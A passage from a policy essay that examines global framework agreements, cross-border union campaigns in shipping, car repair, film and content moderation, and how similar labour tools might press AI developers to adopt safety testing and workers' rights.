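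Hadwiger's 112 companies came from 23 countries, and more than half were from Germany (25), France (15), Spain (12) or Sweden (10). He also looked more closely at the 54 agreements signed or renewed between 2009 and May 2015. Of the companies that signed them, 43 had their headquarters in Europe, one was American and none was Chinese. Such agreements are therefore rare in the two countries whose companies build the most capable AI, and none of the leading developers appears to have signed one.

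### What the company promises

Most agreements repeat standards that states have negotiated at the ILO. Under these standards, employees may join a union and bargain collectively, and the company may not use forced labour or child labour or discriminate. Many agreements add commitments on health and safety, training or the environment. Reusing ILO standards makes the agreements quick to write, and it can extend a treaty's terms to countries that have not ratified it. For example, the United States has never ratified the two main ILO conventions on union rights, but a Swedish company can promise to respect them at its plant in Arizona.

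An agreement on AI safety could not take its standards from a treaty, because no treaty sets out how a developer should test a model for dangerous abilities. The negotiators would have to borrow from frontier safety policies, whose thresholds differ from company to company, or write the standard themselves, although union officials know much less about biological weapons than about dismissals and fire safety.

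A parent company's orders reach its subsidiaries through ordinary management. In its agreement for 2025 to 2030, the French energy company EDF agreed to distribute the text in the companies it controls, to have them discuss it, and to translate it for countries where EDF has a large presence. A subsidiary that leaves the group may no longer be bound by the agreement, although buyers of some EDF subsidiaries agreed to keep to an earlier one for three years.

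Suppliers are harder to reach because they are separate companies. Hadwiger compared his 54 agreements with an earlier review of 68:

| What the text provides for suppliers | Agreements from 1989 to 2008 | Agreements from 2009 to May 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 19% |
| The company informs them of the standards or encourages them to comply | 46% | 44% |
| The company may stop doing business with those that break the standards | 14% | 26% |
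| The standards cover the whole supply chain | 9% | 11% |

Wording within a row still varies a good deal. The Swedish paper company SCA promised to end relations with a supplier that ignored warnings about a proven violation, while the security company Securitas promised only to "consider" not doing business with offenders. Inditex, the Spanish owner of Zara, had the strongest text in the sample. The agreement covers everyone who makes the company's clothes, whoever employs them, and under it the federation gets the list of suppliers, which a union needs to know which factories to check.

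An AI developer could apply this kind of clause to the contractors that employ its data workers. If it also wrote the standards into its purchase contracts, it would have legal grounds to end a contract if the contractor breached them.

### How a complaint climbs to headquarters

Suppose that managers at a foreign plant dismiss an employee for organising a union. At a large German manufacturer that Haipeter and colleagues call "Steel" to protect its identity, the complaint would go through roughly these stages:

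1. The local union tries to settle the matter with the plant's managers.
2. If that fails, it tells IndustriALL, the German union or the works council. An employee can also complain directly through an electronic reporting system.
3. A steering committee takes up the case. The German works council, the European works council, the German union and IndustriALL all have seats on it, and it meets the company's head of personnel at least once a quarter.
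4. Management questions its local managers, while the employee representatives question the complainant and the local union.
5. The two sides compare what they have found and agree on a remedy, sometimes after visiting the site.

The parallel inquiries in the fourth stage are valuable because they give headquarters a second account of events, from people the plant's managers do not supervise. Without the inquiries, headquarters may hear only from the managers accused of breaking the agreement.

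A complaint can easily get stuck on the way. At "Construction", another company in the same study, the global framework agreement (GFA) is one page long and sets out no stages for complaints. A foreign union has to persuade the German union to raise a case, and a German official said that the decision depends on what else is going on. In the last phase of a pay round, "you're not going to place an individual GFA case in that moment". A dismissed worker in another country may therefore have to wait until German pay talks are over.

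Speed would matter more in AI because a developer cannot get a model's weights back after publishing them, whereas a reinstated worker can receive back pay. Quarterly meetings would be too slow for an engineer who learns on Monday that the company plans to skip a test and release the model on Friday. Steel's committee can hold extraordinary meetings in urgent cases, and an AI agreement would need a similar provision, probably with a right to delay the release until the committee had met.

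### Whether anyone can enforce it

Haipeter and colleagues say that nobody can generally take a company to court or call a lawful strike to enforce one of these agreements, so they give great weight to the procedures the parties set up themselves. Wolters Kluwer more cautiously calls the agreements' legal status uncertain. Some agreements do provide for an outside decision. Under EDF's agreement, disputes go first to local representatives, then to national ones, and then to a group-wide committee. After that, the parties can try mediation and, as a last resort, go to the court for the area where EDF has its registered office.

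*A Contract Law Perspective on Global Framework Agreements* defends soft agreements, arguing that contracts also help people coordinate and adapt to events, so a text that no court will enforce may still prevent harm. It recommends mediation and arbitration to strengthen agreements without damaging the cooperation they depend on. This is persuasive where both sides want the agreement to work. Two disputes from 2026 show what can happen when one side does not.

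In April the Finnish lift maker KONE announced a deal with TK Elevator that valued its rival at €29.4 billion. According to the union federation IndustriALL, nobody consulted union representatives beforehand, and they learned of the deal from the financial press. IndustriALL called this a serious breach of a 2021 framework agreement and of works council agreements, and said unions would not cooperate on the deal unless management honoured them. Unions could at least make the same complaint in every country, but they made it after the announcement.

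In 2021 Mercedes-Benz promised IndustriALL that its managers would remain neutral if employees tried to organise a union. When workers at its Alabama plant tried in 2024, the company spent $659,116 on anti-union consultants, according to IndustriALL (2026), and made staff attend meetings against the union. The union lost the vote by 2,642 to 2,045. In March 2026 Mercedes settled charges before the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that handles such disputes, without admitting wrongdoing. It had to post a notice promising not to threaten workers with closure of the plant (Bloomberg Law, *Mercedes-Benz Settles Case Over Alleged Union-Busting in Alabama*, 2026).

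IndustriALL says Mercedes refused throughout to discuss the matter with it, citing the legal proceedings. In May IndustriALL withdrew from the agreement, which was about the only sanction it had. American labour law is weak by European standards, but it produced a signed promise on the factory wall, whereas two years of appeals to the framework agreement had produced nothing comparable. Withdrawal deprives the company of an endorsement it may have valued, but it also means the Alabama workers can no longer point to the agreement, even as a promise Mercedes broke.

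### What the case studies found

Hadwiger reviewed 25 case studies of framework agreements in use, covering 18 named companies and several anonymous ones. He looked for good practice among suppliers and subcontractors and did not grade each agreement overall. The results were uneven. Companies often failed to tell suppliers that an agreement existed, and many local managers and union members had never heard of it. One company dropped an inquiry into abuses at a factory when it found that the factory was not a direct supplier.

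Other cases went much better. Unions used the Inditex agreement to get suppliers in Peru and Cambodia to take back more than 200 dismissed members. Several thousand security guards joined unions at subsidiaries of G4S and Securitas in South Africa and the United States. At the banana company Chiquita, unions recruited up to 5,000 members in Honduras and Colombia after the company signed an agreement. In Brazil, one multinational's agreement gave workers a standard to cite, but they had to stop the machines for two hours before the company put pressure on a supplier to rehire union representatives.

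Sydow, Fichter and colleagues (2014), in *Implementation of Global Framework Agreements*, were more pessimistic. They found "extensive deficits" in how companies and unions put the agreements into practice. They recommended that management and the federations share the work of telling people about the agreement, training them to use it, and building it into daily operations. Their emphasis on telling people fits Hadwiger's evidence, since a worker who does not know about an agreement cannot complain under it.

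The unions give a more positive account. IndustriALL's *When local struggles go global* (2025) describes a dispute at Siemens in India that had gone unresolved for years. The agreement let IndustriALL and the German union IG Metall raise it with Siemens's global management, who helped push for a solution. At Airbus in Tunisia, a complaint about ergonomics and safety led to investment in better equipment. The hygiene company Essity, whose managers meet regularly with Swedish unions and IndustriALL, settled cases in New Zealand, Poland, Turkey and Pakistan.

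IndustriALL calls the failures "the exceptions not the norm", but it negotiates these agreements and has every reason to promote them. A list of victories also doesn't show how many complaints failed. The list is still useful evidence that complaints made under an agreement can succeed. The Siemens case shows how, because the agreement gave the Indian union a way to talk to managers in Germany that it had lacked.

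An absence of reported violations is even harder to interpret than a list of successes. The federation UNI left the review of its agreement with the services company ISS entirely to management, and researchers found that nobody had reported a single violation. It is more likely that nobody was checking for violations than that ISS complied with the agreement in every country where it operated.

### Four European companies in the United States

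*Translating European Labor Relations Practices to the United States Through Global Framework Agreements?* (Helfen, Schüßler and Stevis, 2016) is the best test of whether an agreement can carry a standard into a country where employers tend to resist it. The study compared four multinationals, one Swedish and one German in each of two industries, construction and manufacturing. All four accepted unions at home and had subsidiaries in the United States, where employers commonly resist unions. The evidence came from 41 interviews, including 17 at headquarters and 13 in the American subsidiaries, as well as company documents and official records of labour disputes.

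The framework agreement worked best at the Swedish paper company, where the home union had vetoed a proposed code of conduct in 2003 and demanded a framework agreement instead. American union leaders said the agreement, combined with a later national one, helped them organise a plant in Arizona in 2007 and win a contract in New York in 2009. At the Swedish construction company, headquarters sent a delegation to California after local managers refused to bargain. By 2012 the American managers were meeting the unions every year.

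The German construction company handled complaints informally, mostly by telephone. At a meeting in 2006 the head of its American business acted as if he had never heard of the agreement, and the global chief executive had to remind him of it. The German rubber company resisted more openly. Its works council had wanted clear penalties for violations, but the negotiators settled for a weaker text because they thought it better than none. Under pressure from American and Canadian unions, the company agreed in 2008 to add a promise of neutrality. Five years later its American managers tried to defeat a union in an Ohio plant by having the votes of summer interns counted, but the union won.

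Helfen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two countries represent workers. In Sweden, unions represent employees from the shop floor to the boardroom, so the people who negotiate an agreement can also press headquarters to keep it. In Germany, unions share this role with works councils, which must by law consider the firm's interests as well as its employees'. Management could choose to deal with whichever was more accommodating.

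With only two companies from each country, other explanations are possible. The rubber company belonged to a family that disliked dealing with unions, and 98 per cent of the paper company's manual workers in Sweden were union members. Helfen and two other colleagues later studied twelve companies, most of them German, and found such wide variation that they doubted the home country mattered much. It does seem to matter whether someone who can put pressure on headquarters is willing to do so for employees abroad.

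### Why some agreements work better than others

The later study is the chapter by Haipeter and colleagues, which also appeared in revised form as *From words to action?* (2026). They conducted 81 interviews about twelve agreements and sorted the agreements by whether anyone checks conditions routinely or only after a complaint, and by whether the agreement has its own committee or is an item on the agenda of an existing works council.

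| | Existing works council handles it | New committee handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Action mainly after a complaint | Four companies, with the weakest results | Four companies, with regular case handling but mostly led from headquarters |
| Routine checks or training | No company | Four companies, including the two strongest |

The two strongest cases were a German pencil maker and a Belgian chemical company. At the pencil maker, managers and union officials have audited every site every two years for two decades, with an interruption during the pandemic. The union officials talk to employees themselves rather than rely on what managers tell them. In Peru they found managers suppressing attempts to form a union and tried to resolve the matter on the spot. At the chemical company, a committee that includes employees from Europe, Asia and the Americas visits sites every year. In India it found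 that union representatives at different plants had no way to talk to one another, and the company agreed to set up regular meetings for them.

A separate committee helps partly because it has a travel budget, scheduled meetings and no other business to discuss. The visits also introduce local unions to each other, so they keep sharing information between audits.

None of this proves that better procedures cause better conduct. A company that already gets on well with its unions may agree to stronger procedures and follow them more willingly. The researchers left out agreements with no visible activity, so even their weakest cases are probably better than the worst. The pencil maker also has few enough sites to visit them all, which a company with hundreds could not easily do. Still, the finding is plausible, because an agreement that relies on complaints will receive the fewest from places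 where people are most afraid to complain.

The same is likely true of AI companies, where confidentiality clauses and visas already discourage people from speaking up. A committee that visited each office and talked to engineers in private might learn about a skipped test that nobody would report in writing. Union officials could not judge on their own whether a test for biological weapons risk was adequate, so the committee would need technical experts whom the company did not choose.

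### Agreements that mention AI

According to Wolters Kluwer, an ILO review of agreements signed or renewed in 2025 found growing attention to AI, though older subjects such as union rights and workplace safety remained central. The clearest examples come from the Belgian chemical industry, where Solvay signed a global agreement on digital technology in 2020 with its European works council and its Global Forum, which represents its employees worldwide. IndustriALL supported the talks. mind HR's *Solvay* reports that the agreement provided for assessing how a project would affect people before the company went ahead.

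Solvay later split in two. In January 2025 the new company, Syensqo, replaced the agreement with one that covers AI. The new agreement requires Syensqo to assess the risks to staff before it introduces an AI system, train people to use it, and limit the resulting job losses (mind RH's *How Syensqo (formerly Solvay) oversaw AI deployment through international social dialogue*). Solvay, which now has about 9,000 employees, added AI to its own agreement on 15 December 2025, according to mind HR's *Solvay’s global digitalisation agreement incorporates issue of AI*. The 2020 standard thus continued in both companies, but only because they had once been one company.

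The employees' own representative bodies negotiated these agreements, rather than a global union federation, so they are not framework agreements in the strict sense. They concern companies that use AI and mainly protect those companies' staff. But the duty to assess a system before introducing it has the same form as a duty to test a model before releasing it. An AI developer's union could cite the duty to assess when asking for a duty to test, although most of the people at risk would be outside the company.

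In January 2026, Microsoft, which develops AI as well as using it, signed an agreement with the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the country's main union confederation. Microsoft agreed to share information about AI with union leaders, create channels for workers to influence how AI systems are designed and used, and cooperate on training and public policy. In a separate memorandum with ACTU and three unions, it recognised its own employees' right to union representation. ACTU's *Australian Unions and Microsoft sign agreement on Workers’ Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this a first for a global technology company operating in Australia.

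The agreement has a narrower reach than a global framework agreement. Microsoft's Australian business signed it with a national confederation, so it gives no rights to a Microsoft engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad. It is a "statement of shared intent", under which the two sides will consult in good faith if they disagree. It lets the unions comment on new products but not delay them. Microsoft had already made a deal with the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, which GeekWire reports included a framework for staying neutral when workers organise. The company is evidently willing to repeat an approach from one country in another, but it chooses where, and unions in a third country have no agreement to invoke.

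### A worked example

A real framework agreement might reach only some of an AI developer's workplaces. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 20 workplaces in five countries, including the sites of contractors that supply its data workers. The agreement leaves out some contractors, headquarters tells only some offices about it, and few offices have a union.

| Country | Workplaces | Covered by the agreement | Covered and informed | Covered, informed and unionised |
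|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| India | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The agreement covers 80 per cent of the company's workplaces. People know about it at half of those, and a quarter of the workplaces where they know about it have a union. The agreement is therefore fully usable at 10 per cent of the company's workplaces (0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.10), or two out of 20. None of these shares looks disastrous by itself, but together they allow a company to announce an agreement that covers four fifths of its sites while most of its workforce cannot use it.

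By this calculation, organising workplaces could achieve more than informing them. If headquarters informed all 16 covered workplaces, and a quarter of them had unions, the number that both knew about the agreement and had a union would double to four. If unions instead organised all eight workplaces that already knew about the agreement, it would rise to eight. But organising is far slower and more expensive than sending an email, and in the United States the company might fight it.

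For some safety norms, which workplaces comply matters more than how many. A ban on child labour has to hold in every factory, because managers in each one could break it. A developer usually makes its release decisions in one place, so a rule on testing models could protect users everywhere even if only headquarters followed it. But in this example headquarters is in the United States, where no workplace has a union to notice a breach. A right to refuse dangerous or unethical work is more like the ban on child labour, since each office has to respect it. If DeepMind's London staff won such a right, a framework agreement could extend it to colleagues in California, but those colleagues would still need someone to defend them when they used it.

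### One company at a time

Even an agreement that worked at all 20 workplaces would bind only one developer. This is a more serious drawback for AI safety than for labour standards. A worker in Peru who gets her job back benefits whatever other employers do, but a rival developer can still release a similar model untested and take the careful company's customers.

This worry already affects ordinary framework agreements. An employee representative at the German rubber company told Helfen and colleagues that headquarters sometimes wanted to interpret the agreement differently in the United States, because none of its American competitors had signed one. That dispute was only over tolerating unions. A promise to delay a valuable product would strain an agreement far more, as Anthropic's retreat from its own promise to pause suggests.

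Supplier clauses do not extend a standard to a company's competitors, because the company has power over firms that want its business but very little over its rivals. A cloud provider is in a better position, since rival AI developers may all rent computers from it. It could make safety tests a condition of service, but framework agreements have almost always set conditions for suppliers rather than customers.

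Federations can take the same text to one company after another. The Building and Wood Workers' International had agreements with both construction companies in the American study, and the German company had adapted the federation's standard template. In 2006 the federation brought the two companies together with American unions to discuss implementing the agreements. A federation can therefore carry a norm between competitors, but these two companies went on to treat their agreements differently. A safety norm would need rivals to accept the same obligations at the same time, as clothing brands did when they signed the Bangladesh Accord after a factory collapse.

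## How unions act together across borders

Unions can carry a standard from one company to its competitors if they can make it expensive for any of them to refuse. They have rarely managed this across borders. The best example is the merchant shipping campaign by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which has more than 730 member unions. *Global Collective Bargaining on Flag of Convenience Shipping* (Lillie, 2004) describes it as the most significant existing case of unions coordinating their bargaining internationally.

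### Ships under borrowed flags

A shipowner in Athens can register a ship in Liberia and hire its crew in Manila. The ship then comes under Liberian law, and the owner escapes Greek taxes, labour law and unions. The ITF calls this a flag of convenience, meaning the flag of a country other than the owner's. Its list of countries that offer one reached a record 48 in 2025 (ITF, *Seafarers' Bulletin*, 2026). Lillie remarks in *Union Networks and Global Unionism in Maritime Shipping* (2005) that these states in effect sell their inability to regulate. Crews have little power of their own, because owners can quickly replace them and most seafarers cannot afford to sue in a distant flag state.

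Dockers are in a stronger position. A port cannot move abroad, and a ship that nobody will unload loses money every day. The ITF uses this power on seafarers' behalf. When a ship docks, an ITF inspector may visit. If the owner has signed an ITF agreement, the inspector has a legal right to board, and talks to the crew and checks the payroll. If not, the inspector tries to persuade the owner to sign and can threaten a boycott by the port's workers.

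The possibility of a boycott is often enough to get owners to sign an agreement. Koch-Baumgarten (1998) reports in *Trade Union Regime Formation Under the Conditions of Globalization* that in the early 1980s the unions had needed a boycott, or the threat of one, for only 250 of 2,200 agreements. Many of the other owners presumably knew about those 250 cases.

The unions took decades to get this far. The campaign began in 1948, and for twenty years unions held occasional boycotts that had no lasting effect. At a meeting in 1971, some of them said it had failed utterly, and the member unions agreed to appoint inspectors. Lillie found that even then, inspectors in different countries pursued different aims. Some settled for whatever the crew would accept, and nobody made sure that owners kept paying the agreed wages after the ship sailed. Seafarers who won back pay were sometimes blacklisted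 at home.

In the 1980s and 1990s the ITF trained its inspectors, gave them a shared database of ships and owners, and appointed more of them in Japan, the United States, Russia, India and elsewhere. Koch-Baumgarten estimates that about 20 per cent of flag-of-convenience ships had an agreement in 1990, while Lillie estimates below 8 per cent, perhaps because they counted different kinds of agreement. Both estimate roughly 30 per cent by the end of the decade. At the end of 2025 the ITF had nearly 16,000 agreements covering about 412,000 seafarers. That year its 130 inspectors and their colleagues carried out 10,668 inspections, found problems on 8,403 ships and recovered $60.9 million in unpaid wages.

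As more ships came under agreements, some owners chose to negotiate rather than fight port by port. In 2001 the ITF and an association of shipping companies agreed the first pay scale for the industry. Nearly 500 employers now take part in these talks, and the resulting agreement covers more than 11,000 ships. The latest deal, from June 2025, raises pay by 3.5 per cent in January 2026 and a further 1.5 per cent a year later. Raising wages puts an owner at much less of a disadvantage when hundreds of competitors do the same.

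ITF agreements also give seafarers a right that staff at Google DeepMind would recognise: they can refuse to sail into a designated war zone, without punishment, and go home at the owner's expense. Those who choose to sail get double basic pay. The right is easy to apply because the unions and owners designate the zones in advance, so nobody has to argue on the day about whether a refusal is reasonable.

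### Why the dockers help, and who objects

Dockers get something in return for their boycotts. During the 1990s some shipowners began using low-paid crews to load and unload cargo, which threatened dockers' jobs. The ITF responded by adding a clause to its agreements meant to keep seafarers from doing dockers' work. Lillie argues that this exchange, and the help dockers receive in their own strikes, keeps dockers and seafarers united.

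Dockers have also acted when they had less to gain. *Global Solidarity on the Docks* (Fox-Hodess, 2021) describes how members of the American west coast dockers' union refused to ship arms to fascist countries in the 1930s. But refusing a single cargo is much easier than sustaining decades of inspections.

Some seafarers' unions opposed the campaign. The ITF set its pay rates by European standards, far above Asian wages, so an owner who had to pay them had less reason to hire Asian crews. Koch-Baumgarten calls the system protectionist. Around 1980 British unions boycotted two ships with Indian crews to try to replace an Indian agreement that fell below the ITF's minimum. The Indian seafarers' union sided with its government, and the ITF expelled it. Other Asian unions then threatened to boycott European and Australian ships. The ITF readmitted the Indian union, gave Asia more seats on its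 committees and accepted lower rates for Asian crews. Even so, some Asian unions later helped owners keep two sets of books, one for inspectors and one showing the real wages.

An AI safety standard could cause a similar quarrel. If American and British engineers demanded expensive tests of every model, Indian or Brazilian developers might reasonably suspect that the rule would protect the leading companies' market share. The ITF's experience suggests bringing the likely objectors into the talks before setting the standard, rather than after a boycott.

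The campaign has not abolished flags of convenience, its original aim. Owners abandoned a record 409 ships in 2025, stranding 4,595 seafarers. The ITF also accuses a rival "union", linked to a private company, of selling cheap agreements to owners who want to look respectable. The Maritime Labour Convention, a treaty, now sets legal minimums too, so the unions cannot take all the credit for recent improvements. Still, they made most of their gains in the 1990s, before the treaty existed.

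### The strike against Tesla

On 27 October 2023 the Swedish metalworkers' union, IF Metall, called a strike of mechanics at Tesla's Swedish workshops because the company refused to sign a collective agreement covering terms such as pay and working hours. Bender, a Swedish labour researcher who has written a book on the dispute, counts only about 40 strikers at the start and 80 at the peak. But Swedish law allows other unions to strike in sympathy, and 14 unions from four countries did so.

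In Sweden, dockers refused to unload Teslas, postal workers stopped delivering number plates, and electricians would not repair charging stations. When Tesla tried to avoid the Swedish docks, unions in Denmark, Norway and Finland supported the blockade, according to OnLabor's *Elon Musk Faces Increasing Union Pressure in the Nordics*. A Danish pension fund also sold its Tesla shares, which were worth about $58 million according to a local report cited by Fortune (2023).

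Tesla found a way around nearly every action the unions took against it. It brought cars through Germany by lorry, according to newmobility.news' *Tesla ends Sweden's 3-year strike by buying out every last striker* (2026), and put others on passenger ferries. Bender adds that it replaced strikers with staff from its workshops in at least 14 European countries, using an EU directive on workers sent abroad. When a Swedish factory stopped making a safety component for Tesla, the company had it made in another country. Tesla lost almost every lawsuit it brought over the blockades, but it kept operating.

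By the spring of 2026, state mediators had given up. In Dagens Arbete's *Simon Petersson om den kritiserade jojo-strejken* (2026), Petersson, IF Metall's chief negotiator, said that none of the union's measures had directly threatened Tesla's business. The union decided to send strikers back to work and then call them out again, to make the disruption harder to plan for. In between, Tesla offered them money to leave. After a wave of departures in Malmö, the union told the remaining strikers what had happened, and Petersson suspects that the news persuaded more of them to go. Each departure made the next one easier, the reverse of how Granovetter's crowd grows. The union ended the strike without an agreement on 19 August 2026, after 1,027 days, because it had no strikers left.

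Speaking to Slørdal (2026) for *Tesla-streiken er over. Forbundsleder tar selvkritikk*, the union's president, Marie Nilsson, blamed the union's delay in organising at Tesla, which came to Sweden in 2013. Bender notes that about 40 per cent of union members at Tesla never joined the strike.

These weaknesses mattered, but Tesla was also an unusual opponent. Collective agreements cover 98 per cent of manual workers in Swedish firms of its size, although no law requires employers to sign one. *Tesla versus national models* (Bender, Greer and colleagues, 2026) found that the company had also resisted unions in Germany and the United States, so it had reason to fear that a concession in Sweden would encourage them elsewhere. Even a norm that almost every employer in a country follows can evidently fail if a rich foreign company is willing to pay to avoid it.

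A boycott would probably put less pressure on an AI developer than on a shipowner. A shipowner loses money while the ship is idle and can usually end the boycott by paying somewhat higher wages. Tesla could serve Swedish customers by other routes, and it cared more about the principle than the cost. A large AI company could also easily afford to pay 80 people to leave. Bender says Tesla's severance deals bound the strikers to confidentiality.

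### How AI clauses spread through film and television

Screenwriters and actors have had more success in winning rules on AI, partly because a studio cannot easily finish a film without them. The Writers Guild of America struck from 2 May to 27 September 2023. Under the agreement that followed, studios cannot treat text from an AI system as a writer's work or require a writer to use AI, and they must tell writers when material given to them came from an AI system. In November the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a rule on digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's face or voice. A producer needs the performer's "clear and conspicuous" consent and must give a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use.

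Similar protections soon appeared in Canada, where the American studios make many of their productions. The Writers Guild of Canada obtained its first AI terms in 2024, after its members authorised a strike, and the Canadian actors' union ACTRA negotiated rules on consent and payment for digital replicas in its next main agreement. The unions exchange ideas through international federations, and each agreement gives the next union wording that a studio has already accepted elsewhere. However, every union still had to negotiate these protections with its own employers.

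Joint action has been harder in Britain, where the law bans sympathy strikes. While American actors were on strike in 2023, HBO kept filming *House of the Dragon* in England with a mostly British cast. The British actors' union, Equity, supported the Americans but could not call a strike in support of them. In December 2025, more than 99 per cent of those who voted in an Equity poll said they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. The poll was only indicative, so members who then refused would have had no legal protection.

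SAG-AFTRA has one rule that does not depend on foreign law. Since 2002 it has required its members to insist on the union's contract wherever they work, so a producer in Prague who wants an American star must accept the union's terms for that performance. Prominent AI researchers could try something similar by agreeing to work only for developers that allow outside safety testing, whatever the country. The actors' rule works because the union can discipline members who break it and because many producers want those particular actors. Developers also want particular AI researchers, but the researchers have no organisation that could discipline those who broke the agreement.

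A studio with a good digital replica of an actor could keep producing new scenes during a strike, and AI engineers will soon face a similar problem. The agreement that ended the actors' 2024–25 strike against video game companies lets performers suspend consent for new material from their replicas while they are on strike. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, but human researchers there have no comparable right to stop the systems' work.

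### The content moderators' alliance

Content moderators remove violent and abusive material from social media, and companies often use their decisions to train AI systems. Most work for outsourcing firms rather than directly for Meta, TikTok or Google. On 30 April 2025, moderators formed the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators at a meeting in Nairobi, according to UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* (2025). The nine founding countries were Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, the Philippines, Poland, Portugal, Tunisia and Turkey.

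UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than 40 people in six countries. About 81 per cent of those surveyed said their employer needed to do more for their mental health. The sample is small and may over-represent people in touch with unions, so the percentage is less informative than the details about working conditions. One moderator in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year. Some companies supplied a tool that blurred disturbing images, but workers often switched it off because it slowed them down too much to meet the companies' targets.

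The alliance's first act was to publish eight protocols in June 2025:

| Protocol | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Exposure limits | No more than one hour of the worst material a day, and five hours a week |
| Productivity targets | No quotas for the worst material, and a right to challenge decisions made by algorithms |
| Training | Training before the work starts and every year afterwards, for supervisors as well |
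| Mental health support | Help at any hour, continuing for at least 24 months after the contract ends |
| Secure jobs | Permanent contracts and a living wage |
| Safety committees | Representatives whom the workers elect |
| Migrant workers | Contracts in the worker's own language, and housing independent of the employer |
| Union rights | No interference with organising, and bargaining with recognised unions |

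UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025) addresses the eight protocols to TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI by name. The alliance chose these companies because they set the targets and rules that the outsourcing firms follow. Perrigo reported in *New Global Safety Standards Aim to Protect AI's Most Traumatized Workers* (2025) that it was unclear, when the protocols came out, whether any technology company would sign them. One contractor, Telus, said it believed it already complied with all eight. Yet UNI Global Union had accused Telus of dismissing union activists in Turkey earlier that year, which would breach the eighth protocol.

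The closest to a success came through a global framework agreement, an older kind of instrument. Teleperformance, another large contractor, signed one with UNI Global Union in 2022 and promised not to oppose organising. Its moderators in Colombia have since formed a union and won a collective agreement, and UNI says those in Portugal and Kenya are following. The 2022 agreement came before the protocols, so it is evidence for framework agreements more than for the alliance.

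The moderators' main difficulty is that companies can move the work to another country. After an exposé of conditions at a contractor in Kenya led to two lawsuits, Meta switched to a contractor in Ghana, where pay and conditions were reportedly worse. Both countries now have unions in the alliance, but Meta can choose among many other countries. The ITF, by contrast, could reach a ship under any flag, because the ship still had to dock somewhere.

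### Alpha Global

The most direct attempt to unite an AI developer's workforce across borders was Alpha Global, which UNI announced in January 2021. It brought together 13 unions with members at Alphabet, Google's parent company, from ten countries including the United States, Britain and Switzerland. The unions promised to support one another and hold the company to account. Alphabet was not a party to the alliance and had no obligation to bargain with it.

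Alpha Global appears to have won no agreement with Alphabet, and it has had little public presence since. When the company announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, employees protested in Zurich and London through their own national unions. The 2026 campaigns for layoff protection in America and union recognition in London have also been largely national. The alliance may have helped organisers share information, which would leave few public traces. But most of its unions had few members at the company, and the alliance had no way to interrupt Alphabet's business, so managers could ignore it with few consequences.

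### What a campaign on AI would need

Four conditions seem to matter most in these cases:

| | Ships | Tesla in Sweden | Film and television | Content moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A place where work can be stopped | The port | Ports and workshops, but Tesla found other routes | The set and the writers' room | The contractor's office, but the client can move the work |
| Legal sympathy action | In some important port countries | Yes, in all four countries | Not in the United States or Britain | Depends on the country |
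| Steady funds | Union budgets and payments from shipowners | Strike pay from a large union | Members' dues | Help from a global federation and a German foundation |
| A standard that is easy to check | Pay rates | A signed agreement | Credits and consent forms | Time limits, but less so for the quality of support |

Koch-Baumgarten doubts that other industries can copy the ships campaign, because a factory that moves abroad escapes its old unions while a ship keeps coming back to their ports. Lillie is more hopeful and thinks unions in other industries could look for similar weak points in their employers' supply chains. Yet even in aviation, where the ITF also has members, unions have avoided the inspector model. AI is hard to classify because the models move across borders more easily than any ship, but the computers that run them do not.

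Engineers can delay the next model by stopping work, but existing models need only a few people to maintain them and will keep earning money. Data centres depend more on physical work, as ports do. They need electricians, builders and cooling specialists, and Swedish electricians have already refused to service Tesla's charging stations. To get around a boycott, a company could send its customers' requests to a data centre in another country, much as Tesla sent cars by lorry. Moving the training of its largest model would be harder, because few sites have enough chips and power. A boycott could therefore probably slow a new model more than it could interrupt an existing service.

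Chip production is even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the chips used to train leading models. But TSMC has long operated without a union, and modern chip plants can run for some time with few people. Samsung reported no disruption to production when thousands of its workers went on strike in South Korea in July 2024. Stopping a chip factory would also punish careful developers along with reckless ones, whereas an ITF inspector can single out one ship. Dockers wouldn't be much help either, because AI chips are valuable and light enough to send by air.

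The law is a bigger obstacle. Most leading developers are in the United States, which bans sympathy strikes, or in China, where the state permits only one official union federation. When Britain restricted such strikes in the 1980s, the ITF lost one of the four countries its boycotts had mainly depended on. The Nordic countries have large data centres and more permissive laws, but Finland tightened its rules in 2024 and limited political strikes to 24 hours. Sympathy action also generally needs a lawful labour dispute to support, and a disagreement over how a company tests its models might not count as one.

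Workers would also want a reason to stop work. Dockers protected their own jobs when they helped seafarers. Electricians and builders earn good money from the data centre boom, so a campaign to slow AI would ask them to give up work for other people's safety. They might take part if the campaign also demanded union labour on building sites, but they might settle once they had won that demand.

Money should be less of a problem. If 1,000 engineers earning $300,000 a year each paid 1 per cent in dues, they would raise $3 million, enough to employ 15 full-time inspectors at $200,000 each. The ITF covers the world's ports with 130 inspectors. The ships campaign also has an income that does not depend on donors, because the agreements shipowners sign include payments to a welfare fund and to unions. The moderators' alliance, by contrast, relied on a German foundation to support its first meeting.

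Inspectors would still need rules they could check. An ITF inspector can compare a payslip with a pay scale in minutes, but two experts could argue for weeks about whether a test for biological weapons risk was good enough. Unions would do better to begin with rules that leave little room for argument. They could demand, for example, that every developer give outside testers access at least 30 days before a release, or take lifelong bans on criticism out of its contracts. An inspector could check the first from a dated access log and the second by reading the contracts.

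## How binding agreements check compliance and punish breaches

Dated logs and written contracts are easy to check, but inspectors need access and breaches must carry penalties. Unions and clothing brands agreed to both in the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract that held rival companies from several countries to the same rules.

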